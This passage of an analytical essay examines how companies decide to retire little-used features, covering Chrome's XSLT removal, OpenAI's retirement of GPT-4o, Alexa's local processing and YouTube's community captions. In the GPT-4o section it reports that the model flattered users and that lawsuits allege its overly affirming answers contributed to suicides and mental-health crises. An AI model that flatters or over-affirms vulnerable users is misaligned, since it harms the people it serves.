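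People who choose a minimal sound system may also be more likely to refuse data collection. Suppose 10,000 out of 100,000 Linux users have only ALSA, and 10% of them share data, compared with 50% of everyone else. Mozilla would receive data from 1,000 ALSA users and 45,000 others, and would estimate ALSA's share at 2.2% instead of 10%. Nobody knows the real figures, so the case doesn't prove that Mozilla would have decided differently with complete data. The affected users could install PulseAudio, use a small program that imitates it, or get a version of Firefox with ALSA support. The loss was probably an irritation for most of them, although some had avoided PulseAudio because it didn't work well for them.

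Developers can look for users whom usage statistics miss by switching a feature off for a few people before removing it for everyone. *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025) describes how Google could do this by disabling a feature in 1% of Chrome downloads and watching for bug reports. This can reveal needs in organisations that share no statistics. But it relies on people complaining, and companies seldom install the early test versions where Chrome's developers first try out changes. So if one or two people report a problem before a change reaches the main release, Chromium's developers expect about a hundred times as much trouble afterwards, but they recognise that a change with no early reports may still cause a major problem.

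### Severity, alternatives and opt-outs

Because counts are unreliable in these ways, Chromium's developers also consider how badly removing a feature will break a page. They sometimes open a random sample of affected sites and sort them by how serious the damage is. They treat a missing border as much less serious than a page that no longer scrolls, so the sorting roughly measures the feature's value per use.

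Chrome's developers also ask whether websites can do the same thing another way. They generally consider it high-risk to remove an ability that has no substitute, however minor. This explains much of the difference between showModalDialog, which had no good replacement, and features that disappeared quietly. Plans to remove SMIL, an old way of animating drawings, stalled partly because a handful of its uses had no widely supported alternative. Chrome kept WebSQL, a way of storing data, until the developers could show that a new method was fast enough for a partner whose application relied on WebSQL.

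A substitute for a removed feature helps only if someone installs it. Chromium's developers note that nobody maintains a substantial part of the web, including historical archives, so even a trivial fix will never reach those pages.

When developers expect a removal to hurt a few people badly, they can offer an opt-out, a setting that keeps the old behaviour for one user, website or company. Opt-outs can also show how many people need a feature, because switching it back on takes some effort. When Chrome removed an old way of creating security keys, the team used data on how many companies had turned on the opt-out to decide when to delete the code. That number is more informative than the original usage count, but it still leaves out companies that share no data.

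### XSLT and the case for removing it

The removal of XSLT in November 2026 tested all of these rules. XML is a common format for storing and exchanging data, and XSLT is a language for turning that data into a readable page. Browsers support a version standardised in 1999. A website can use it through XSLTProcessor, a JavaScript interface, or by adding a line at the top of an XML file to link it to formatting instructions.

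In October 2025, Mason Freed of the Chrome team proposed removing both XSLTProcessor and the line in XML files that applies an XSLT stylesheet. Freed's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (2025) reported that XSLTProcessor appeared on 0.01% to 0.1% of page loads, averaging about 0.05%, and that the stylesheet line appeared on about 0.001%. Google's later article on Chrome for Developers, *Removing XSLT for a more secure browser*, gave a lower figure of about 0.02% for all XSLT use.

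An average of 0.05% would be about 385 million page views a month, fifty times the level at which Chrome's developers usually consider removal safe, so low use alone would not have justified the decision. Freed argued that XSLT put all of Chrome's users at risk, including those who never opened a page that needed it. Chrome relied on libxslt, an ageing piece of software that had no maintainer for about six months of 2025. Software of this kind is prone to memory errors that let attackers run their own code, and XSLT had been the source of several recent high-profile attacks. Microsoft (2026) also called XSLT a disproportionate security risk, and the makers of Firefox and Safari supported its removal.

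Low use still contributed to the risk. Freed explained that because few people used XSLT, libxslt received much less maintenance and security checking than the parts of a browser that every page needs. A little-used feature can therefore become more dangerous over time, which strengthens the case for removing it.

The main drawback of keeping XSLT is then the risk to people who don't use it, which the usual comparison of value with maintenance costs leaves out. Suppose 3 billion people use Chrome, and flaws in XSLT would cause one in a million of them to lose $1,000 in a year. The expected loss is $3 million a year, and removing XSLT is worthwhile if it does less harm than this to the people who need it. Freed didn't publish an estimate of either the expected loss or the harm from removal.

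### What the survey of affected sites found

To find out how much would break, Freed examined about 220 sites that used XSLT. About 75% had no visible problem when he switched it off, partly because some sites already had a backup method. The other 25% were missing parts of the page or showed raw data.

Google also offered a replacement script, which does XSLT's job in JavaScript and usually takes one extra line of code to install. It repaired 82% of the broken sites. The main obstacle for the rest was a browser security rule that limits what a page can load from other websites. The share of XSLT sites left broken is therefore:

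25% × 18% = 4.5%

That is only about ten of the 220 sites. Even if Freed's sites were a random sample, the true figure could be from about 2% to 8%. If these sites had average traffic and XSLT appeared on 0.05% of page views, about 17 million page views a month would remain broken. At that rate, the total harm would stay below the $3 million in the example above only if each broken page view caused less than about 1.5 cents of harm.

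The 4.5% figure also holds only if every owner of a broken site installs the script. If none did, the figure would be 25%, or about 96 million page views a month. Google offered a browser extension for users of sites that are never repaired, but those users have to know that XSLT is the problem and that the extension exists.

Most of the developers who commented in public opposed the removal. In the discussion of the proposal, one asked why Chrome couldn't run the script automatically when needed, instead of leaving every site owner to add it. Chris Harrelson, one of the reviewers, answered that building it into the browser and maintaining it would be much harder than it seemed. The script also had drawbacks for sites that could use it. Lawson-Perfect (2026), who develops Numbas, a system for online maths tests, found that it was 1.4 megabytes and took a couple of seconds to load. He considered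 writing his own replacement so that people who had designed themes for Numbas wouldn't have to rewrite them.

### Governments, social care and telecoms

A survey of websites found through Chrome's counter can't show how much XSLT matters inside organisations. One of the public discussions Freed linked to had a title warning that the removal would break government websites. Other warnings came from companies whose customers used XSLT without knowing it.

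Mosaic, a case-management system that British councils use for social care, relied on XSLT to display its forms. According to Willson's *Browser changes affecting Mosaic forms*, once Chrome stopped supporting XSLT, users of older versions of Mosaic would see a blank screen and lose access to all the information in a form. Far fewer people work in social care than use Chrome, but a social worker who can't open a child's file may have no other quick way to find what is in it. The supplier removed the dependence on XSLT in version 26.1 and urged councils to upgrade before November 2026.

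Business software had similar problems. Several screens went blank in GoFileRoom, a document system for accountants. Thomson Reuters' *Google Chrome v146 compatibility issue with GoFileRoom* first told customers to turn off Chrome's automatic updates immediately, then said this was unnecessary because only test versions of Chrome were affected. Customers who kept updates off for long would have missed Chrome's other security fixes, although the change was itself meant to improve security. Nintex's *XSLT deprecation in Google Chrome browser* explains that the makers of K2, which companies use to automate office procedures, released fixes before the deadline. In October 2026, Windows Forum's *RD Web Access Fails in Edge and Chrome When XSLT Is Disabled* reported that a Microsoft web page for connecting to remote computers could fail without XSLT, and that Microsoft was still working on a fix.

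These warnings suggest that switching XSLT off early was useful. When Chrome's reviewers approved the plan in October 2025, they asked Freed to disable XSLT in test versions as soon as possible to find problems he might have missed. Thomson Reuters noticed its blank screens about eight months before the change reached ordinary users.

The most detailed objection came from a telecoms supplier. In *Request to retain XSLT support due to telecom CPE architecture*, Kharichev (2026) wrote that his company's routers send out XML and rely on the browser to turn it into settings pages. The routers last 7 to 15 years, and many can't be updated. He also wrote that two major customers generated about 150 requests per second per server. Each server would then receive nearly 390 million requests a month, about the number of page views that use XSLT at Freed's average rate. But the system also handles communication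 between machines, and Kharichev didn't say how many of the requests came from people viewing pages.

Freed replied that communication between machines would continue to work, because Chrome was keeping XML itself. He said people could install the extension to see the pages of a router that can't be updated, and a browser that never updates would keep XSLT. He also offered to help with the change. The extension gives Kharichev's customers a substitute. A technician can install it once, but a company with thousands of routers in people's homes would have to explain it to each customer who wants to change a setting.

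### The switch-off on 17 November 2026

Google kept to its announced date, although the version number had changed from 155 to 158. Newswire's *Chrome 158 drops XSLT, New Zealand sitemaps show raw code* (2026) compared the source code of Chrome 157 and 158 and found that XSLT was no longer on by default in 158. Taylor's *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn’t Broken* (2026) also reported the change two days after the release. Websites that join a trial, and companies that use an administrator setting, can keep XSLT until 17 August 2027.

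The first published effects were mostly cosmetic. Newswire looked for the sitemaps of 50 well-known New Zealand organisations. A sitemap is an XML file that lists a site's pages for search engines, and many sites used XSLT to make it readable for people too. Nine of the 36 sitemaps Newswire could read, including those of the national statistics office and two large banks, relied on XSLT and now appeared as raw code in Chrome. Search engines read the underlying file, so the change didn't affect how they found pages.

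Nine of the 36 organisations (25%) had the feature, far more than XSLT's share of page views, because hardly anyone opens a sitemap in a browser. In this case, the low usage count correctly indicated that the feature had little value. Newswire didn't test internal systems or routers, where a failure would matter more.

It is too early to know how much harm the removal did. By early December 2026, less than three weeks had passed, and the companies most likely to suffer could still turn XSLT back on. The effects will be clearer once they lose that option. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Edge Retires Native XSLT* (2026) reported that Edge would switch XSLT off by default in December and remove the override in summer 2027. Firefox has a similar administrator setting, according to Mozilla's *XSLTEnabled*.

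Chrome's decision to remove XSLT is reducing its use. WordPress, which many small businesses use to build their websites, dropped XSLT from the sitemaps in its next version, and Yoast, a popular add-on, did so the day after Chrome's switch-off. Measured use will be lower in 2027, partly because people had no choice. Usage figures collected after a company announces a removal are therefore weak evidence that the removal was right.

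### Deleting unused code automatically

Meta and Google also delete code from their own systems, and software finds much of it. Meta's system, SCARF, had deleted more than 100 million lines in over 370,000 changes in five years, according to the company's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023). It combines an analysis of which parts of the code refer to each other with records of which parts run. Google's system, Sensenmann, was making over 1,000 deletions a week and had removed nearly 5% of the company's code in C++, one of its main programming languages, according to *Sensenmann: Code Deletion at Scale* (Norman, 2023).

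Both systems look for code that nobody uses, which is much safer to delete than code that few people use. But rare use and no use look the same for long periods. If a program runs only in January to prepare tax forms, a system that proposes deleting code after six months of inactivity will flag it every year.

Google therefore relies on more than the usage record. Programmers can put code on a list of exceptions, for example if it serves as a teaching example or runs somewhere that doesn't send records to the system. Engineers also review the proposed deletions. Because Google keeps old versions of its code, they can restore something deleted by mistake, but that may not help if they discover the mistake during the emergency the program was written for. Both companies' figures cover how much code they removed but not how often they had to restore some of it.

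AI agents have made it easier to remove software features. In 2026, a WordPress contributor used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write a patch that removed the XSLT feature from sitemaps. The agent deleted the obsolete code, changed the code that referred to it and updated the tests. Browser makers had already decided to stop supporting XSLT, so the feature wasn't chosen by usage count. But if agents make deletion quick while finding out who depends on a feature still takes people weeks, companies may be tempted to delete more features based on usage counts alone.

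## AI assistants: what was retired for low use and what was kept

AI companies have dropped some uses that make up a tiny share of the total and put extra work into others that are about as rare.

| Use | Reported share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 0.1% of users a day | OpenAI retired it in February 2026 |
| Keeping Alexa voice recordings on the device | Under 0.03% of customers | Amazon ended the option in March 2025 |
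| Conversations with signs of suicidal planning | About 0.15% of users a week | OpenAI built tests and responses for them |

The two OpenAI shares aren't fully comparable, because one is daily and the other weekly. But they are close enough that a simple usage threshold can't explain why the company removed one use and worked to serve the other.

### GPT-4o's first removal and return

OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Low use can't have been the reason, because GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for the previous 451 days, as Wu (2026) calculated in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

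Users protested within hours. In one Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep the model. In a message reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, he added that the company "will watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models.

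In October 2025, Altman described GPT-4o as a model that some users loved and that was harming others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. He also promised to keep it available to paying adults. Three months later, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model.

### How many people 0.1% was

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

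The company didn't say how many people still used GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) applied the 0.1% share to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000. Applying it to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users gives 800,000. If having GPT-4o instead of a newer model was worth $10 a month to each of them, the retirement cost users $12 million a year on the low estimate and $96 million on the high one.

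The share also understates interest in the model, because only paying subscribers could choose it, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) pointed out. If 5% of users had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users was 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. A daily figure also leaves out most people who used the model once a week. Still, even a 2% share would mean that 98% of subscribers didn't use it on a given day.

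Companies differ widely in what they regard as little use. Chromium's developers would call a browser feature on 0.1% of page views widely used.

### What users said they had lost

Some users described GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quoted a person recovering from a chronic illness who called it "a lifeline". It helped them ration their energy, prepare questions for medical appointments and get through flare-ups. Newer models can do these tasks too, so the loss to an ill user depends on how much GPT-4o's tone and familiarity mattered to them.

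*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that protesters wrote on X over nine days in August 2025. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion. Many also objected to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a smaller OpenAI model to sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 36.7% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28.2% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Only 11.4% mentioned personalised help with work, study or daily life, or a history of working together. Like Lai, Wu therefore found that attachment was a more common complaint than losing a practical tool.

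Neither study can show how the typical GPT-4o user felt. Both searched for a hashtag that called for keeping the model, so they mostly found people who wanted that. The accounts in Wu's study would be between 0.8% and about 6% of GPT-4o's daily users, depending on the estimate of daily users, and some may have belonged to people who never used it. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, according to Small (2026), but signing takes little effort and doesn't show how much anyone lost.

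### Whether the newer models were good substitutes

Many protesters thought that newer models had less empathy. To test this, Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted conversations about problems such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. An AI judge scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
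| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. In a conversation with a child who self-harmed, GPT-4o's early replies scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

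These results are evidence against the idea that newer models can't respond with empathy, but they don't show whether a particular user could get the same help from one. The scripted users had no history with any model, and nearly all the empathy scores were close to the maximum, so differences would be hard to detect. Keeman and Keeman also tested GPT-5-mini, not GPT-5.2, which OpenAI was offering as the replacement.

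Some objections were about the new model's competence rather than its warmth. An English-speaking user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said it struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. That complaint dates from GPT-5's first days, and OpenAI released two major updates before it retired GPT-4o for good.

People with technical skills had another option because OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its API, a paid service that lets programmers connect their own software to its models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were building their own versions this way. But Wu found that OpenAI never released a permanent API version of the final GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. The newest permanent version available dates from November 2024.

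Business, enterprise and education customers had access to GPT-4o for longer than individuals. They could use it in custom GPTs (assistants that users set up with their own instructions) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### The case for retiring GPT-4o

Flattery and lawsuits both strengthen the case for retiring GPT-4o, though OpenAI's announcement mentioned neither. The company had withdrawn one update to the model in April 2025 because it flattered users. By February 2026, OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). This AI-generated summary also presents the retirement as a response to those harms, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that this was the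 reason.

A few serious harms can outweigh many small benefits. If 99,000 people each got a benefit worth $10 a month from GPT-4o and 1,000 people each suffered harm equivalent to losing $1,000 a month, the monthly benefits would total $990,000 and the harm $1 million. Removing the model would then be right, even though 99% of its users would lose something.

The people who benefited may also have been similar to those at risk. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising their social skills with a friendly chatbot, but warned that some users could grieve for the model as they would for a friend. Strong attachment is therefore poor evidence of whether the model helped or harmed a user.

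One user suggested charging $10,000 a month for GPT-4o to find out how badly people needed it. Only people who were both attached to the model and rich would pay that much.

GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT is not a clear example of harm from relying on usage counts under the three tests for a removal. Low use was one of the stated reasons, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model was worth more than it cost to keep, and the newer models were a good substitute for only some users. OpenAI was still running versions of GPT-4o for API customers, so keeping it in ChatGPT would have cost less than running a model for ChatGPT alone. But the company would still have had to test it, maintain its safeguards and bear the legal risk.

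### Retiring models by age

OpenAI also retires models that many people use. In January 2026 it reported that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2, and in June it removed GPT-5.2. Models now generally stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after a successor appears, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. GPT-4o stayed for 190 days after GPT-5 replaced it as the default. Low use may therefore have affected the timing of GPT-4o's removal more than the decision to remove it.

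OpenAI kept two other models for longer after retiring their successors. In May 2026 it announced that it would retire o3, a model built for difficult reasoning, and GPT-4.5, citing their "limited usage" in its *Model Release Notes*. It published no usage figures. Only paying users could choose these models, and only through the settings, so some of the low use was because they were hard to find.

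OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT on 26 June after 30 days' notice and scheduled o3's removal for 26 August after 90 days' notice. Users could continue existing GPT-4.5 chats with GPT-5.5. Both retired models clearly had low use, but newer models were probably adequate substitutes for most purposes.

Retiring a little-used model can also remove features that people reach through it. OpenAI had just removed canvas, a separate panel for editing text and code, from GPT-5.5. Paying users could still use canvas only through older models, so each retirement of an older model left them with fewer ways to reach it. OpenAI had moved the editing functions into ordinary chats, which gave most of these users a substitute. Counting the people who chose an older model wouldn't show how many chose it for canvas.

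### Alexa's local processing and Google Assistant

Amazon's smart speakers normally send what people say to the company's servers. A setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" kept the audio on the device and processed it there. Amazon ended the setting on 28 March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. The company said that less than 0.03% of customers used the setting and that it was focusing on the privacy controls people used most.

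The setting worked on only three devices, in the United States, with the language set to English, so few customers could have used it. If 3% of all customers met these conditions, 0.03% of all customers would be 1% of those able to use the setting. Some of the people able to use it had probably never heard of it.

Amazon's other reason was that Alexa's new generative AI features needed the computing power of Amazon's servers. Keeping the setting would have meant maintaining an older way of processing speech for a few devices. Amazon switched the affected customers to a setting that stops it from saving their recordings. This is adequate for people who only object to Amazon keeping what they say, but not for a therapist who must not let a patient's words leave the room, and who can now only mute the speaker or unplug it.

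The removal of Alexa's local processing comes closer to a clear example of harm than the retirement of GPT-4o does, because Amazon cited low use and the substitute doesn't meet the strictest version of the need. Evidence is missing on how much the setting mattered to the people who used it.

In January 2024 Google announced that it would remove from Google Assistant 17 features it described as underutilised. Users could no longer send an email or move an appointment by voice, for example, though they could still send text messages, make calls and create appointments. Most people could do the removed tasks by hand on their phone instead. Someone who can't use their hands may not have that option, and a count of voice commands doesn't show who gave them.

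### ChatGPT's router

GPT-5 came with a router, software that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering and can take minutes. Before that, users had to choose a reasoning model from a menu, and few did.

Three days after the launch, Altman said that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025) observed that the old figures showed how few people had ever used the menu to switch from GPT-4o. The rise shows that low use was partly a result of the design, but the figures don't measure how many of the slower answers were better.

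On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped routing questions to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users could still choose a reasoning model themselves. OpenAI described the change in its release notes as a way "to maximize choice", and told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience.

There are two other explanations. An anonymous source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because people didn't want to wait, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Reasoning models also cost more to run, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treated saving money as the motive. Both explanations could be true, but with only one anonymous source for the loss of users, nobody outside the company can tell how much each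 contributed.

Later changes suggest that cost wasn't the whole reason. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of a model for paying subscribers because it had observed that "users prefer faster responses". By mistake, it also shortened the longer setting meant for people who wanted more thorough answers, and didn't restore it until 4 February. In September 2026 it ended automatic switching to reasoning for subscribers to Plus and to Pro, its most expensive plan. OpenAI explains in its help pages that even asking ChatGPT to "think harder" doesn't trigger the switch.

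If OpenAI did remove the router to protect its daily user count, it may have harmed people who occasionally ask a hard question. Suppose the router sends five of a person's questions to a slow model, each wait takes 20 cents' worth of their time, and one of the five answers is worth $10 more to them than a faster model's answer. The person gains $9 overall. But they notice all five waits and may never find out which question the faster model would have gotten wrong, so they might use ChatGPT less even though it is more useful to them.

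OpenAI removed the router after use of reasoning models had gone up, so this was not a removal for low use. It is an example of optimising for something else, whether engagement, cost or speed. Since August 2026, free users who know that their question is hard have been able to press a "Think" button instead. People who don't realise that a quick answer about a medicine or a contract might be wrong have no reason to press it.

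### Conversations about suicide

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and wrote tests for these conversations. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult ones, it judged that an updated GPT-5 responded properly 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

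Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name a trusted contact in ChatGPT. If automated systems and trained reviewers conclude that a user may be at serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT may tell the contact and encourage them to get in touch with the user.

OpenAI's figures come from its own tests, and a test answer can follow the rules without helping anyone. Keeman and Keeman's results provide some outside support for the claim that newer models recognise crises better. But they also found that newer models were more likely to give advice that should come from a professional, so better recognition doesn't mean that people in a crisis are safer overall.

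Serving such a rare need also burdens other users. Suppose that 1,500 out of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake, so only about one in eight flagged people would be at risk. Human reviewers can catch many of these mistakes before the system contacts anyone, but not when software switches models mid-chat.

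GPT-4o's users complained about this kind of switching. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. In Wu's study, 7.9% of the posts with interpretable content were mainly about interventions like this. The switching may protect one small group of users, but it overrode another small group's choice of model.

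Free users lost the automatic transfer of conversations that showed distress when OpenAI withdrew the router from them. According to The Decoder's article on the router, OpenAI justified this by saying that the fast model now scored better on safety tests. When OpenAI later ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro users, it kept an exception for safety. Paying users could therefore miss a better answer to a hard question if they didn't switch models themselves, but they didn't have to switch manually in a crisis.

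### Cheaper ways to serve small groups

AI has lowered the fixed cost of meeting some rare needs. In June 2024 Google added 110 languages to Google Translate, its largest expansion so far, using a language model that is good at learning closely related languages. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that, according to Meta, no AI system had transcribed before.

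Adding a language to an existing speech recogniser can cost much less than building a separate one. If a language has 10,000 speakers, a separate recogniser that costs $1 million to build would cost $100 per speaker, while adding the language to an existing model with $20,000 of recordings and testing would cost $2 per speaker. At that price, a company might add even a language that hardly appears in its usage figures.

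The results are still worst for the languages with the least data. Meta reported that its system got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages, but in only 36% of those with less than ten hours of recordings. Even at a 10% error rate, about 40% of five-letter words would contain at least one error if errors were spread at random. Such a transcript may be good enough to find a topic in a recording but not to note the dose of a medicine.

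Companies may also keep improving support for the largest languages first. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's dictation in June 2026, it reported that errors had fallen by at least 10% in the "top languages tested". It also reported gains in some others, including Urdu and Vietnamese, but didn't mention the smallest languages.

Coding agents, which write software from instructions in ordinary language, can lower the cost further. A programmer who charges $100 an hour and needs 50 hours to adapt a program to one person's tremor would cost $5,000. Some disabled people now build such tools themselves with an agent on a $20 subscription. Success stories are a poor guide to how well this works in general, because people seldom write about the tools they abandoned. Agents also reduce the cost of building a tool more than the cost of maintaining it, and if a system update breaks software with a single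 user, nobody else will notice.

Home-made tools also depend on their platforms. In September 2026 OpenAI announced plans to retire custom GPTs and offer a way to convert them into plugins, which combine instructions with connections to other software. Someone who relies on a custom GPT that a stranger built years ago may have to find its maker or rebuild it.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has ranked plugins partly by whether people keep using them after installing them. This is a sensible way to filter out disappointing plugins, but someone might need a plugin for appealing against a refused disability benefit only once. Even if it helped them, the ranking would treat it like a plugin that people tried and disliked.

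### What separates the two groups

Legal risk could explain both of OpenAI's decisions, since the lawsuits gave the company a reason to retire GPT-4o and to handle conversations about suicide better. A user who loses a favourite writing partner has no comparable legal claim. But legal risk can't explain why Google and Meta added languages with few speakers, because nobody could have sued them for leaving those languages out.

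The protests of August 2025 brought GPT-4o back almost at once, but only for a time. Posts in Wu's collection peaked in February 2026, yet OpenAI retired the model anyway. By then the company could point to improved successors and low usage. The first protest may have given users six more months, which was useful to anyone who needed time to adapt.

The cost of supporting each use explains more of the cases. To keep GPT-4o and Alexa's local processing, OpenAI and Amazon would have had to maintain them separately from their main products. People talk about suicide with whichever model they are using, so OpenAI can't avoid those conversations by retiring a model, and training the main model to respond well helps everyone who has one. A new language can likewise share a model with hundreds of others. If this explanation is right, rare needs are safest when a company can meet them by improving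 something that most people already use.

How much a use is worth to people may also have affected what was kept, since few needs are more serious than preventing a suicide. But no company has published an estimate of value per use for anything it retired or kept, and the most valuable use in this group also carried the greatest legal risk. The cases are few and known mainly because a company gave a percentage or users protested. To separate the explanations, researchers would need cases in which a service is vital to a few people, expensive to run separately and unlikely to lead to a lawsuit if it closes.

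## Accessibility and emergency services with few users

Disabled people and people in an emergency sometimes depend on services that hardly anyone else uses. YouTube's viewer-written captions, British phone boxes and English railway ticket offices came under threat partly because of low use. YouTube ended the viewer-written captions, but many phone boxes and nearly all the ticket offices were harder to close because outside bodies had a say.

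### YouTube's community captions

From late 2015, any YouTube channel could let its viewers write captions for its videos, either in the original language or in translation. Deaf viewers used the captions to follow speech, and bilingual fans wrote them to translate Korean pop lyrics and interviews. In July 2020 YouTube announced that it would end the feature on 28 September. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube To Shutter Community Captions Feature*, YouTube said that people rarely used the feature and that it attracted spam, abuse and poor-quality captions.

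Data Horde (2020), a volunteer group that archives disappearing web content, quoted the company's usage figures. In the previous month, fewer than 0.001% of channels had published community captions, and the captions had appeared during less than 0.2% of watch time.

The second limit is 200 times the first, mainly because a few channels attract most of the viewing. Suppose ten of a site's million channels, or 0.001%, publish community captions. If each gets 200 times as much viewing as the average channel, together they account for 0.2% of watch time. Data Horde cited an estimate that at most 0.006% of YouTube channels had more than 100,000 subscribers, so a tiny share of channels can reach millions of people. Older captions may also explain part of the gap, since people kept watching videos that viewers had captioned in earlier months.

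Even the larger figure doesn't show how many people depended on the captions. YouTube had about a billion visitors a month, according to British Deaf News' *YouTube is dropping Community Captions* (2020). If they all watched the same amount, 0.2% of watch time would equal all the viewing of two million people. A better denominator for deaf viewers would be the time watched by people who need captions. If those people made up 2% of all watch time, and nobody else used community captions, the captions could have covered up to a tenth of their viewing.

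Toby Corazzo, a 14-year-old deaf blogger, told British Deaf News that he didn't believe community captions were little used, because many of the videos he watched had them. He and YouTube could both be right, because he also said that captions affected what he chose to watch, which means he would have come across them far more often than a typical viewer.

### Spam and the approval rule

Spam was a real problem, since contributors could get their own captions published by approving them from several accounts. In August 2019, viewers on the French version of YouTube saw the title of a video by PewDiePie, one of the site's most popular creators, replaced with an instruction to subscribe to a stranger's channel. Another creator had just switched the feature off because he was tired of translating contributions back into English to check them for swearing and altered links. Data Horde told this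 history in a series of articles before publishing *YouTube Community Contributions Archive Now Available* (2021).

YouTube responded by requiring creators to approve every contribution themselves. Many captions then waited indefinitely for a creator to review them, and British Deaf News reported that use of the feature fell. The low figures of July 2020 therefore partly reflected a rule YouTube had introduced eleven months earlier.

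The design also kept use down. Rikki Poynter, a deaf YouTuber and campaigner, pointed out that viewers could write captions only on a computer, although most people watched on phones, and that the option was hard to find. In the BBC's *#DontRemoveYoutubeCCs*, Liam O'Dell, a deaf journalist, said that many creators had never heard of it. He had searched YouTube's channels for instructions and found none, although Data Horde's history mentions video tutorials from 2017. Poynter had spent years campaigning against viewers who filled captions with jokes, but she wanted YouTube to repair the system rather than close it.

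To save the captions, Data Horde's volunteers scanned more than 50 million videos and kept going for a month after the feature closed. They found 207,785 videos (about 0.4%) with captions, titles or descriptions from viewers, and 93,499 with published captions. Because captions needed approval before publication, more videos had drafts (127,164) than published captions. YouTube had added automatic captions to over a billion videos by 2017, so the scan covered less than a twentieth of the site, and more videos probably had community captions than the scan found.

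Those 93,499 videos kept their captions because YouTube preserved everything creators had already published. Viewers lost the drafts and, more importantly, the ability to caption later videos this way.

### What replaced the captions

After YouTube ended community captions in September 2020, a video could still get captions from its creator, a paid service or YouTube's speech recognition. Creators who had recently published community captions on at least three videos were offered six months of free access to Amara, a captioning service, which YouTube later extended to twelve months. On the day community captions ended, YouTube also launched a new model for automatic English captions and said it made far fewer errors, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Revamps Auto-Generated Captions, Creator Subtitle Tools As It Nixes Community Contributions* (2020). YouTube promised a "Trusted Captioner"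 role for 2021 that would let creators give helpers access to their captions.

Deaf users doubted that these were adequate substitutes. The British Deaf Association told the BBC that automatic captions were too poor to replace the feature. Poynter said that the words had improved but that the captions were not divided into sentences and lagged behind the speech. She added that many disabled creators could neither write captions themselves nor pay someone else to. YouTube closed the feature although more than 470,000 people had signed a petition to keep it by mid-August 2020.

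In 2026 YouTube's captions still came mainly from creators and from automatic captioning. YouTube's accessibility plan, which Canadian law requires, lists both, along with a button for reporting caption errors and continued work on AI to improve the automatic captions. The plan gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether deaf viewers can now follow the videos that volunteers used to caption. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2020, and automatic captions for clear English speech are probably much better than they were. But deaf viewers had to manage with the older captions in the meantime, including during the pandemic, when Corazzo's school was setting lessons with links to YouTube.

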